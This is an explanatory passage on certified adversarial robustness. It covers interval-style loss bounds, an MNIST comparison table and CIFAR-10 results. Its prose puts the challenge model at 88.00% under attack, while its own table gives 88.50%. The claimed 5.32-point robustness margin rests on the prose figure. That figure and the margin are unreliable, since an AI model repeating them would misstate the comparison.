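RobustBench has no MNIST ranking, and the best results at a budget of 0.3 come from a different kind of training. Because PGD can miss the worst perturbation, training for certified accuracy replaces the loss it finds with a figure that can't be too low:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{PGD}},y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ L_{\text{bound}}(\theta,x,y).$$

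The simplest way to get such a bound is to carry a range for every value through the network. Suppose a unit computes $2a-b$, and an attack within the budget can vary $a$ from 0 to 0.3 and $b$ from 0.7 to 1. The result must lie between −1 and −0.1, so a ReLU after it always outputs 0. At the last layer, the program computes the loss from the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logit for every other class. If the correct class still has the highest logit, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. Training lowers this loss, which favours weights that keep the ranges narrow.

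The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests had been trained for proofs of this kind:

| MNIST network | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for proofs (2020) | 98.38% | 93.96% | 93.32% |
| TRADES | 99.48% | 92.81% | – |
| Challenge model | 98.53% | 88.50% | – |

The newer network's certified 93.32% is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, while the challenge model's 88.00% under the best attack so far is an upper bound. The newer network is therefore at least 5.32 points more robust at this budget. It loses almost no accuracy on unaltered digits, and its true robust accuracy is known to within 64 images. The 93.32% figure dates from 2020, so later networks may have passed it.

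The same approach does badly on CIFAR-10. The designers of the 2020 MNIST model trained a CIFAR-10 network for proofs at a budget of 8, and it has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly. Ranges widen with each layer, and a network that has to keep them narrow can't draw the fine distinctions that photographs need. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its certified accuracy is very close to its true accuracy under attack, but the 2017 challenge model is still 44% accurate under the strongest known attacks.
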